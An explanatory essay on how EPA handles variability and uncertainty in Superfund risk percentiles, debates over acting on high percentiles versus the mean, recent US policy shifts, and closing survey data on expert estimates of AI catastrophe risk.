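At the invented timber yard, the median risk was 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the risk at the 95th percentile was 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose now that the assessors are unsure of the median. They think it equally likely to be above or below 5 × 10⁻⁶, and about two-thirds likely to be between half and twice that figure. In statistical terms, their uncertainty is lognormal with a geometric standard deviation of 2. The analysis then works as follows:

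1. In the outer loop, the computer draws one possible median, say 8 × 10⁻⁶, and treats it as true for the time being.
2. In the inner loop, it draws 5,000 hypothetical residents from a distribution with that median and records their risks. These form one complete risk curve, with a 95th percentile of about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵.
3. The computer returns to the outer loop and draws another median, say 3 × 10⁻⁶. The next 5,000 residents give a second curve, with a 95th percentile of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.
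4. After 1,000 passes through the outer loop, the assessors have 1,000 curves, which together form a band.
5. They read the 95th percentile from every curve and sort the 1,000 results. About 95 per cent of them lie below the 950th, which is the upper 95 per cent bound.

The loop sizes come from an example in the technical appendices to the 2001 guidance, the first of which is EPA's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001). With those sizes, the computer draws five million values for each input.

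Because both spreads at the timber yard are lognormal, a formula gives the same answer:

Upper bound = 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 3¹·⁶⁴⁵ × 2¹·⁶⁴⁵ = 9.5 × 10⁻⁵

The power of 3 converts the median resident's risk to the risk of the resident at the 95th percentile. The power of 2 converts the best estimate of that second risk to a figure that the assessors are 95 per cent sure the true risk does not exceed. The table gives the results for other residents.

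| Resident's percentile | Lower 5 per cent bound | Best estimate | Upper 95 per cent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90th | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 95th | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99th | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99.9th | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Each row of the table represents a resident at a different percentile of risk, and the columns show the assessors' uncertainty about that resident's risk. The risk rises by a factor of about seven from the 90th percentile to the 99.9th, and by a factor of nearly ten from the lower bound to the upper bound for any one resident. At this site, ignorance of the median therefore matters more than the choice of percentile within the RME range.

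### Reading the band

Assessors can also start from a level of risk and ask how many people exceed it. In EPA's illustration, the best estimate is that 10 per cent of people have a risk above 10⁻⁶, and the assessors are 95 per cent sure that no more than 20 per cent do. They could express the same uncertainty as a range for the risk of the person at the 90th percentile. Their best estimate of that risk is 10⁻⁶, and they are 95 per cent sure that it is no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁶.

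At the timber yard, the best estimate was that about six residents had a risk above 10⁻⁴, but the assessors can be 95 per cent sure only that the number is no more than about 90.

EPA also works through an example in which people swallow contaminated soil. They differ in how many days a year and how many years they spend at the site. The assessors are unsure how much soil a highly exposed person swallows and how long the longest stay is. Three equally plausible studies suggest 50, 100 or 200 milligrams of soil a day, and the longest stay may be anything from 26 to 40 years. The computer draws 250 combinations of these uncertain values and 2,000 people for each. The central estimate of the risk at the 95th percentile is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and 90 per cent of the estimates lie between 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.1 × 10⁻⁵.

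Nearly all of that range comes from disagreement between the three studies. The assessors turned the studies' results into a distribution by treating every intake between 50 and 200 milligrams as equally likely. The middle 90 per cent of those intakes spans a factor of 3.3, and the resulting risks span a factor of 3.4. But three results do not show that every value between them is equally likely, so the range depends partly on judgement. EPA recognises this problem and suggests calling such a range a "credible interval" or "probability band" to distinguish it from a statistical confidence interval.

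When only one or two inputs are uncertain, EPA prefers a simpler method, in which assessors run an ordinary simulation several times with low, middle and high values for those inputs. In the soil example, three runs gave 95th-percentile risks from about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The runs give a range for the risk, but not the probability that it is near either end.

### What happens when assessors mix the two

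An ordinary simulation can combine both kinds of spread in a single curve. At the timber yard, the computer would draw a new median for every hypothetical resident, instead of keeping one median for a whole population. The two spreads then combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

Combined spread = √((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) = 1.30

This is a geometric standard deviation of about 3.7, which puts the 95th percentile at 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. That is higher than the best estimate for the resident at the 95th percentile, 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, but still too low to be a cautious bound on that resident's risk, because the assessors can be only 68 per cent sure that the true value is below it.

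According to EPA, the mixed curve represents a randomly selected individual. Given what the assessors know, there is a 5 per cent chance that a randomly chosen resident of the timber yard has a risk above 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. That could be useful to an insurer, but a Superfund official has to decide about a highly exposed person, and the mixed curve does not show how sure the assessors are of that person's risk.

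The gap widens as the assessors become less certain:

| Geometric standard deviation for the uncertain median | Best estimate at the 95th percentile | Upper 95 per cent bound on that estimate | 95th percentile of the mixed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

With a geometric standard deviation of 3, the upper bound exceeds 10⁻⁴, the level at which EPA generally acts. There is a 14 per cent chance that the resident at the 95th percentile has a risk above that level. An official who saw only the mixed curve would read 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ and might conclude that the yard was safely below that level.

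### EPA's missing percentile

EPA's 2001 guidance tells risk managers to decide which percentile represents the RME person and how to use information about uncertainty in the high-end estimates. It gives them a range and a starting point for the percentile, and specifies that the range lies "on a distribution of variability", but it gives them no number for the uncertainty.

EPA uses the figure of 95 per cent in its examples of what a two-dimensional analysis can produce, but it does not require officials to be 95 per cent sure before they leave a site alone. In one example, the assessors are 95 per cent confident that the RME risk is below the level of concern, and they stop the analysis there. In another, there is a 95 per cent probability that the hazard quotient at the 95th percentile is below 16, which offers little reassurance because the usual limit is 1.

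Officials may choose a higher percentile when the risk estimates are very uncertain. They are then using a percentile that describes differences between people to compensate for ignorance about the risk, and the RME range may not extend high enough for this. At the timber yard, if the uncertainty in the median has a geometric standard deviation of 2, an official who wanted a figure of 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ could choose about the 99.6th percentile of the best-estimate curve. With a geometric standard deviation of 3, the equivalent is about the 99.95th percentile, which is above the RME range.

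The correction also obscures the official's aim. The official wanted to be 95 per cent sure of protecting all but 100 of the 2,000 residents, but someone who reads that EPA used the 99.6th percentile may think that it set out to protect all but eight.

More data can make the correction unnecessary. If the uncertainty about the median came entirely from having too few soil samples, taking four times as many would lower the upper bound from 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, provided the average stayed the same. EPA says the average concentration may add little to variability but a great deal to uncertainty. Adults' intake of tap water has the opposite effect, because people differ widely but large surveys have measured the differences well.

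### Where EPA deals with uncertainty instead

EPA deals with much of the uncertainty before anyone draws a risk curve, by using cautious values for some inputs. For example, it uses the upper confidence limit on the average concentration, which was 1.25 times the sample mean in the well example and 3.6 times the sample mean at the wildlife refuge. The refuge figure is slightly more than the factor of 3.1 between the best estimate and the upper bound at the timber yard, so the uncertainty assumed for the timber yard is not extreme.

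The cancer slope factor is usually an upper limit as well. Scientists typically give animals high doses of a chemical, count the tumours, and fit a curve that they extend down to the much lower doses people receive. They then use an upper confidence limit on the slope at low doses, generally the 95 per cent limit, instead of the best-fitting slope. This is one reason the federal regulation describes acceptable risks as "upper bound" figures.

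A higher slope factor raises everyone's calculated risk by the same proportion, so the person at the 95th percentile stays there. An official who chooses the 95th percentile of a Superfund risk distribution is usually also choosing a high estimate of the slope factor, although only the percentile for people appears in the decision.

Upper limits compound as high exposure inputs do, so the overall percentile for uncertainty may be well above the 95th, though nobody chose it. If the concentration and the slope factor are independent and each is uncertain with a geometric standard deviation of 2, multiplying their 95 per cent upper limits gives a risk at the 99th percentile of uncertainty, nearly twice the true 95 per cent bound.

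The confidence limit on the slope allows for chance variation in the number of tumours, but not for the possibility that the chemical affects people and animals differently, or that the dose-response curve has a different shape at low doses. If such errors are large, the true risk may exceed even the combined upper limit.

A two-dimensional analysis of a Superfund site would not normally capture these errors either. EPA discourages assessors at individual sites from putting a distribution on a chemical's toxicity to people, because it wants national agreement on each chemical first. The resulting band can therefore look narrow while omitting one of the largest uncertainties.

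EPA handles much of the remaining uncertainty through judgement. When data on exposure are missing, it may use a standard value from the upper end of a range, borrow data from another part of the country, rely on professional opinion or narrow the scope of the assessment. Assessors can compare the results of several models of how a chemical will spread through groundwater, but the comparison does not show how likely each model is to be right.

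### The National Research Council's advice

In 1990 Congress told EPA to have the National Academy of Sciences review the agency's risk assessment methods. The Academy gave the work to its research arm, the National Research Council. *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the resulting report, suggested that uncertainty in health risk assessment "might be uniquely large" compared with other areas where science informs policy. As EPA later summarised it, the Council's committee saw a need to both describe uncertainty and capture variability. The committee warned that refusing to quantify uncertainty created a "false sense of certainty".

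The report also dealt with the default assumptions that EPA uses when evidence is missing. An appendix, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (Finkel, 1994), presented the view of some committee members that EPA should give equal weight to whether each assumption is scientifically plausible and whether it is cautious. An assumption could meet both standards without anyone knowing what percentile of uncertainty it represented.

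In 2009 another committee, in a report published by the National Academies, recommended that EPA decide when planning an assessment how much analysis of uncertainty and variability is needed, and use more complex methods only where the decision requires them. It also recommended redefining the reference dose to account for the probability of harm. The committee noted that differences in people's susceptibility are often hard to describe with confidence. Problems like this can delay an assessment, as they did for decades with dioxin.

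According to EPA's account of the two reports, neither committee named a percentile of uncertainty for officials to act on. EPA has carried out two-dimensional analyses anyway, including one of children's exposure to arsenic from wooden play sets and decks.

### A panel of experts

When experts give different probabilities for the same event, the spread reflects uncertainty. Suppose that 100 engineers estimate the chance that a dam above a town will burst this century, and 95 of them put it below 10 per cent. The 95th percentile of their estimates is then about 10 per cent. This distribution counts engineers by their answers to one question about one dam, so it doesn't show that one townsperson in 20 has a risk above 10 per cent. If the most worried engineer is right, everyone below the dam is in more danger than the other engineers think.

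The spread in expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe also comes from ignorance. If the catastrophe would affect everybody, the median and the 95th percentile don't represent people with different levels of exposure. A government that acts on the median estimate is choosing how far to guard against the possibility that most of the experts have put the probability too low, not choosing to protect the average citizen and neglect the rest.

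EPA has also used experts to describe uncertainty, including in case studies on how many deaths fine particles in the air cause and how far climate change will raise sea levels. These judgements are closer to the AI question than the range of risks among residents of a contaminated site. Within the Superfund programme, the nearest equivalents are the upper confidence limit on the concentration and the upper-bound slope factor, not the RME range.

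Even those comparisons are imperfect, because the 95 per cent limit on a concentration is calculated from measurements, whereas the 95th percentile of a panel is a count of opinions. If 95 of the 100 engineers relied on the same faulty survey of the dam, their agreement would not make it 95 per cent likely that the chance of a burst is below 10 per cent. The percentile also depends on which engineers took part.

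It is also hard to check afterwards whose probability estimate was right. Assessors who are unsure of the average concentration in a well can take more samples, and their estimate will approach the true value. But the dam will either burst or hold, and neither outcome would show whether the probability had been 2 per cent or 20 per cent.

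## Why act on a high percentile and not on the average?

At the timber yard, the mean risk was about 9 in a million and the risk at the 95th percentile was 30 in a million. One clear reason to use the mean is that multiplying it by the number of residents gives the expected number of cancers. Supporters of a high percentile argue that some people can be in serious danger even when the average risk is low, that some harm is permanent, and that protecting people too little is usually a worse mistake than protecting them too much. Critics think that acting on high estimates wastes money and can even leave people less safe. Some of these arguments are about differences between people and others are about uncertainty, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

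### Fairness to the most exposed

Imagine two villages of 2,000 people. In one, everybody has an added lifetime cancer risk of 10⁻⁵. In the other, 20 people drink from a contaminated spring and have a risk of 10⁻³, while everyone else has none. The mean risk is 10⁻⁵ in both villages, and so the expected number of cancers is 0.02 in both. But each of the 20 spring drinkers has a risk ten times the upper end of EPA's acceptable range, and an official who looked only at the mean would not act to protect them.

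Federal regulation supports this concern for the most exposed residents, since it limits the risk to an individual and not the number of cancers in a town. Their neighbours' safety does little to justify exposing them to a high risk. Residents of a contaminated site usually did not choose the risk, and the firms that saved money by dumping the waste may be the only ones who gained from it.

However, an official cannot use fairness to decide how high the percentile should be. In the second village even the 95th percentile of risk is zero, because the people who drink from the spring are only 1 per cent of the population. To account for their risk, the official would have to use a percentile above the 99th or assess them separately, like the gardeners at the timber yard. Money spent on reducing the risk to 20 people could also prevent more cancers somewhere else, and the people who would get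 those cancers are individuals too, even though nobody can name them in advance.

The fairness argument also applies only to differences in risk between people. If everyone in a town has the same unknown risk, caution needs a justification other than fairness.

### Harm that cannot be undone

EPA lists severe or irreversible harm among its reasons for choosing a higher percentile. If officials leave too much contamination in the soil, they can dig it up ten years later, but they cannot undo the exposure residents have already had. The cancers may not appear for decades, so officials may also be slow to discover the mistake. Money spent on an unnecessary cleanup cannot be recovered either, but officials can stop spending once they learn the site is safe.

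This is a good reason to act early, but it does not always favour acting on a high estimate. Suppose that a chemical is moving towards an aquifer. There is a 20 per cent chance that it would do $15 million of irreversible harm there and an 80 per cent chance that it is harmless. A full cleanup costs $4 million. A $1 million barrier would hold the chemical back for five years, by which time researchers will know whether it is dangerous.

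| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% × $15 million = $3 million |
| Clean up now | $4 million |
| Build the barrier, and clean up later only if necessary | $1 million + 20% × $4 million = $1.8 million |

The barrier has the lowest expected cost because it keeps open the option of preventing the harm. An official who acted on the 95th percentile would assume that the chemical was dangerous and spend $4 million on a cleanup at once, since a barrier would seem wasteful if a cleanup had to follow anyway. (These figures ignore discounting and assume that the research gives a clear answer.) In this case, expected cost is enough to justify a precaution against possible permanent harm.

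### When one mistake costs more than the other

The most precise argument for a high percentile is that the two kinds of error have unequal costs. Suppose a water company must install filters to remove a chemical from its supply but does not know how much of the chemical will arrive each year. If it installs too little capacity, each kilogram that gets through does *a* dollars of harm. If it installs too much, each kilogram of unused capacity wastes *b* dollars.

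Let *x* be the capacity that the company installs, and let F(*x*) be the probability that the amount of the chemical is no greater than *x*. The best capacity follows in a few steps:

1. One more kilogram of capacity saves *a* dollars if the amount of the chemical is above *x*. The expected saving is *a* × (1 − F(*x*)).
2. The extra kilogram wastes *b* dollars if the amount is *x* or less. The expected waste is *b* × F(*x*).
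3. The company should keep adding capacity as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected waste. It should stop when they are equal: *a* × (1 − F(*x*)) = *b* × F(*x*).
4. Rearranging gives F(*x*) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

The best capacity is therefore the percentile *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the distribution. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, because a newspaper seller can use the same formula to decide how many copies to stock.

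Suppose a shortfall costs $9,000 per kilogram, spare capacity costs $1,000 per kilogram, and every amount from 0 to 100 kilograms is equally likely. The formula gives 9,000 ÷ 10,000, or the 90th percentile, which is 90 kilograms. The expected annual loss is $45,000 at that capacity, $125,000 at the mean of 50 kilograms, and $50,000 at 100 kilograms, which would cover every possibility. The company can therefore be too cautious, although the penalty in this example is small.

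The formula also shows how unequal the costs would have to be for a given percentile to be the best choice.

| Percentile | Cost of a unit too little, compared with a unit too much |
|---|---|
| 50th | 1 to 1 |
| 90th | 9 to 1 |
| 95th | 19 to 1 |
| 99th | 99 to 1 |
| 99.9th | 999 to 1 |

The ratio rises by a factor of 111 from the low end of the RME range to the high end. The table shows the ratio an official would have to accept to defend the 99.9th percentile on these grounds. It does not show EPA's own view of these costs, because EPA did not derive the range from estimates of them.

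The result depends on two assumptions. One is that losses grow in proportion to the error, so a shortfall of 20 kilograms is twice as bad as one of 10. If losses instead grow with the square of the error and are equally severe in both directions, the best choice is the mean.

The formula's other assumption is that some quantity has to be covered, as a flood wall has to be at least as high as the water. Some health risks fit this assumption. If a chemical does no damage below a certain dose, and scientists are unsure what that dose is, they can set a limit that is probably below it. But EPA generally assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no safe level. The formula does not apply to such a risk, and the expected harm depends on the mean.

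### The case for the mean

In 1986 two Harvard scholars of public policy, Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, gave the example of a chemical with a cancer risk of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. Scientists think that the lower figure is 90 per cent likely to be right. The expected risk is:

0.9 × (1 in 100,000) + 0.1 × (1 in 10,000) = 1.9 in 100,000

The average risk, 19 in a million, is about a fifth of the high estimate and almost twice the most likely one. If the chemical reaches a million people, removing it prevents 19 cancers on average, even if an official thinks doing too little is much worse than doing too much. An official who thinks so can put a higher value on each cancer prevented, and will then act on smaller risks. Using 1 in 10,000 as the estimate would overstate the number of cancers to expect.

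Relying on high estimates can also lead people to choose the greater danger. Nichols and Zeckhauser compared two chemicals. The first is known to cause cancer in 1 person in 10,000 per year of exposure. The second has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless and a 5 per cent chance of causing cancer in 1 person in 1,000 per year. The second's expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first, but an official who compared worst cases would ban the second and leave people exposed to the first.

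A dislike of gambling does not change this for an individual. People pay $200 to insure a house against an expected loss of $100 because a fire would ruin them and the premium would not. But with either chemical, a person gets cancer or does not, so only the probability matters. For a society, the number of cancers can matter too. If 100,000 people are exposed, the first chemical causes about ten cancers a year, while the second has a 5 per cent chance of causing 100. Somebody who thinks 100 cancers are more than 20 times as bad as ten could reasonably prefer the first. Nichols and Zeckhauser were very sceptical of such views and thought them largely irrelevant to pollutants that cause a few scattered cancers. Such views are harder to dismiss when the risk is a single catastrophe.

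#### How exaggeration distorts priorities

If every estimate were too high by the same factor, officials could still rank risks correctly. Nichols and Zeckhauser's main complaint was that the factor varies. In their example, one substance is twice as dangerous as another, but assessors overestimate the greater risk by a factor of two and the smaller by a factor of ten, so the less dangerous substance appears to be the more dangerous one.

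| Substance | True risk (illustrative units) | Overestimated by a factor of | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Less dangerous | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The less dangerous substance now appears two and a half times as dangerous as the other, and officials will probably regulate it more strictly. If the two are competing pesticides, farmers will switch to the one that causes more cancer.

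Differences like this can arise even when assessors always follow the same rules. For example, if they always use the results from the most sensitive species, the risk estimate tends to rise with the number of species tested, so a well-studied chemical can look worse than a less-studied one. Cautious inputs also compound. Multiplying five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, gives 32 times the expected risk.

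Comparing a cautious estimate of one risk with a less cautious estimate of another could have blocked a 1985 EPA rule that sharply reduced the lead allowed in petrol. The rule's benefits were at least three times its costs, but critics objected that refiners would use more benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the benzene risk from workers with exposures more than 1,000 times higher than the public's, using cautious assumptions throughout. It had counted the harm from lead much more strictly, including only effects near current exposures, and possible deaths from heart disease only among white men aged 40 to 59. The rule went ahead partly because even the cautious estimate for benzene was fewer than four cancers a year from service stations, and partly because further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene emissions overall.

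These criticisms apply most strongly to the upper limits that EPA uses for uncertain quantities, such as the cancer slope factor. They apply less to the RME percentile itself, because an accurate assessment does not exaggerate the risk to a resident at the 95th percentile. They matter again if officials use that resident's risk to decide which sites deserve the most money, because that risk doesn't reflect how many people live at each site.

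#### What a cancer averted costs

Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), in *How Costly Is "Clean"?*, estimated that at the majority of the 150 Superfund sites they studied, EPA's chosen cleanup would avert fewer than 0.1 cancers, at a cost of more than $100 million per cancer averted. The most cost-effective 5 per cent of the spending accounted for more than 99 per cent of the cancers averted.

At the timber yard, for example, a mean risk of 9 in a million among 2,000 residents gives an expected 0.018 cancers. A $5 million cleanup that removed the whole risk would cost about $270 million per cancer averted. Even if every resident had the risk at the 95th percentile, the cost per cancer averted would still be about $80 million. The small population affects this cost more than the difference between the mean and the 95th percentile does, so changing the percentile alone would not make many of these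 cleanups look cheap.

Cancer is only one of the harms that cleanups prevent. In a press release, EPA (2026) credits them with fewer birth defects, lower levels of lead in children's blood, and increases of up to 24 per cent in the value of homes within three miles. These benefits would strengthen the case for cleanups, but they would have to be very large to justify spending $100 million per cancer prevented at sites where not even one is expected. Hamilton and Viscusi's stronger point is that some cleanups prevent far more cancers for the money than others, so moving money from the least productive to the most productive would prevent more cancers without a larger budget.

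Federal guidance on regulation leans towards expected values. In Circular A-4, its guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of major regulations, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asks agencies for central or expected estimates as well as high and low ones. A January 2025 executive order directed OMB to withdraw a 2023 revision of the circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The circular does not govern decisions at individual Superfund sites, so EPA can use expected values to judge a national rule and the RME to judge a contaminated yard.

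### The defence of caution

Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, challenged the claim that EPA's methods greatly exaggerate risk. He argued that critics often compared cautious estimates with the median or most likely value, when the mean can be much higher. Nichols and Zeckhauser had accepted that the mean was usually above the most likely estimate. The size of the gap between the two depends on how uncertain the scientists are.

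If the uncertainty in the risk is lognormal, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the risk. The table shows what this implies.

| Geometric standard deviation | Mean ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean falls | 95th percentile ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 64th | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 71st | 3.3 |
| 10 | 14 | 88th | 3.1 |
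| 30 | 325 | 96th | 0.8 |

In the last row, a small chance of a very large risk pulls the mean above the 95th percentile, so acting on the 95th percentile would be less cautious than acting on the mean. Uncertainty that large is extreme, but it may not be absurd for some carcinogens. Nichols and Zeckhauser cited an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which the estimates varied by a factor of 35,000 depending on three choices about how to apply results from rats and mice to people.

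The 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is at most about 3.9 times the mean. (The ratio is e to the power 1.645σ − σ²/2, which is largest when σ is 1.645.) The maximum is about 15 for the 99th percentile and nearly 120 for the 99.9th. As long as the lognormal shape is roughly right, a single, deliberate choice of the 95th percentile therefore cannot produce the enormous exaggerations that critics describe. Exaggerations that large can arise when assessors choose a high percentile separately for each of several inputs. For example, if they multiply five independent inputs, each with a geometric standard deviation of 2, and set all of them at the 95th percentile, the result is about 90 times the mean.

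The mean is also less practical when uncertainty is very wide, because it depends on the least likely outcomes, which scientists know least about. If they revise the geometric standard deviation from 10 to 30 and keep the same median, the 95th percentile rises by a factor of six and the mean by a factor of 23. An official who wants a figure that changes less with new evidence may prefer the 95th percentile for that reason alone.

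Finkel's other reply was that assessments leave things out. Assessors cannot calculate a risk for a chemical that nobody has tested, and they may miss the combined effect of several chemicals or the greater susceptibility of some people. Suppose that an assessment makes the risk from the known chemicals three times too high, but omits other chemicals whose combined risk is twice the true risk from the known ones. The two errors cancel, but that would be a coincidence at any particular site, and it would not correct the ranking of one site against another. An allowance for missing risks is easier to check if assessors state it openly instead of relying on errors elsewhere in the calculation.

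The argument continued inside the committee that wrote the National Research Council's 1994 report. Finkel wanted EPA to choose default assumptions that were both plausible and cautious. Two other members, Roger McClellan and Warner North, replied in a separate appendix, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* (1994), that scientists should use all the relevant evidence and officials should decide how cautious to be. This division of labour suits a risk distribution, because the assessors can report the whole curve and the official can choose a point on it. It is harder to maintain when the evidence cannot support a distribution. Somebody still has to choose between a rat study and a mouse study, and even Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted that for some of these choices the only way to get probabilities was to ask several experts for their opinions.

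### The dispute since 2025

The second Trump administration has sided with the critics. In May 2025 the president signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order on how federal agencies use evidence. The order directs employees to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires them or where they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. Employees must also document uncertainties, including how these carry through a model to its results.

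The order does not define "overly precautionary", and EPA's percentiles do not obviously qualify. One of the order's examples is a projection of the right whale population that the National Marine Fisheries Service had considered "very likely" wrong. The timber yard's 95th-percentile risk is different, because 100 residents face a higher one. A point estimate that combined so many high inputs that no real person could face that much risk would be easier to challenge as overly precautionary. The order also exempts the non-scientific aspects of decisions. EPA's pesticide office described its percentile as partly a matter of social values, so officials could argue that at least part of the choice is exempt.

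In April 2026, EPA's deputy administrator, Fotouhi, applied the same criticism to the agency's toxicity values. His *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026) objected to cautious assumptions "stacked on top of each other" in the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), EPA's central database of these values. His main example was ethylene oxide, a gas hospitals depend on to sterilise equipment. Critics had complained that its IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than the levels found naturally in the body. According to Fotouhi, the choice of dose-response model and the use of an upper confidence limit had alone made the value up to five times too low. He told EPA's programme offices to take over the development of toxicity values and to review their past use of IRIS values.

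The comparison with natural levels is suggestive but not conclusive, because the body's own ethylene oxide might also cause some cancers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* defends the assessment, which took a decade and went through independent review. It notes that in 2025 a National Academies committee supported EPA's methodology for IRIS assessments, and that Fotouhi had represented a medical sterilisation company as a lawyer.

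Changing a chemical's toxicity value could change a Superfund cleanup goal even if the percentile stayed the same. If EPA cut the slope factor for the chemical at the timber yard by a factor of five, the risk at the 95th percentile would fall from 30 in a million to 6 in a million, and the cleanup goal would rise from 3.3 to about 16 milligrams per kilogram. Moving from the 95th percentile to the 90th instead would raise the goal only to 4.9 milligrams per kilogram.

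EPA has made a similar argument about sewage sludge that farmers use as fertiliser. In July 2026 it published non-binding draft guidance on PFOA and PFOS, two persistent industrial chemicals in the sludge. The agency accused the previous administration of relying mainly on the worst hypothetical scenarios (Heller, 2026, *EPA takes fresh look at 'forever chemicals' on farmland*). It blamed this focus for a misconception that every use of sludge would harm the public (Mondaq, 2026, *EPA Seeks Comment On Draft Guidance For Reducing Risk From PFOA*).

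#### Has EPA changed the Superfund rule?

So far, neither the 2025 order nor EPA's latest plan for Superfund has changed the RME or the range from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile. EPA announced the plan, the *Superfund Solutions Initiative*, on 3 June 2026. In it, EPA promises to align risk assessment with "gold-standard science", address the risks specific to each site, and anticipate how the community will use the land. The plan does not mention the RME or percentiles. Most of it concerns faster investigations, earlier short-term cleanups and better project management.

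Lawyers who advise companies on Superfund read the initiative in much the same way. National Law Review's *EPA's Superfund Solutions Initiative* (2026) finds no sign in the announcement that EPA intends to revise the National Contingency Plan, and another article in the same publication notes that the initiative creates no new regulatory requirements. In March 2026, ten months after the order, EPA still listed its 2001 guidance on probabilistic assessment among its current Superfund documents. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) lists eleven steps the agency took under the order between August 2025 and January 2026. They include a new assessment plan for fluoride and a proposed rule on industrial chemicals, but none concerns exposure at Superfund sites.

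The promise to "modernize" risk assessment could still matter in practice, because local data can raise or lower an estimate. They lowered it for the railway workers. EPA cites Butte, Montana, where mining and smelting left lead in the soil, as one example of the new approach. On 1 June 2026 the agency proposed a stricter cleanup level for homes there and a larger cleanup area that would include another 7,100 homes.

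## How widely do expert estimates of AI catastrophe differ?

Individual experts' estimates range from zero to near certainty. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1 per cent in one group of sceptical forecasters and 25 per cent in a group of worried specialists. Even the lower figure is ten times the highest added cancer risk that EPA generally accepts for one person (10⁻⁴).

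### The latest surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

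In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. In total, 1,489 people answered the three versions of this question. Of these, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent, so the upper quartile is about 25 per cent.

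AI Impacts had asked researchers the same question in 2023. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few answers change. If 2 per cent of the later respondents had said 5 instead of 10, the median across the three versions would have been below 10.

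The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks narrower questions. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) how likely AI was to kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article gives the overall medians. FRI had asked nearly the same question in 2022, and Hadshar reports those results in a post written with the institute.

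| Group | Year of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In 2022 the experts' median estimate for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and in 2026 it was about twice theirs. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though less time remained until then. The 2026 answers came from a different panel, so they do not show that anyone changed their mind.

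The forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if it can already match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

### The 2022 tournament and its record

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October. They debated in teams, and FRI gave prizes for good explanations. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population to below 5,000 by 2100. The median of the 29 AI experts was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median of the 88 superforecasters was 0.38 per cent, and their upper quartile was 1 per cent.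 A few people answered exactly zero.

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so FRI rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The five AI experts who did this best had a median extinction estimate of 0.24 per cent, less than a tenth of the median for all the experts. This may mean that better forecasters see less danger, but five people are too few to settle that, and people can also score well by knowing how their colleagues think. Superforecasters, for example, beat the experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another.

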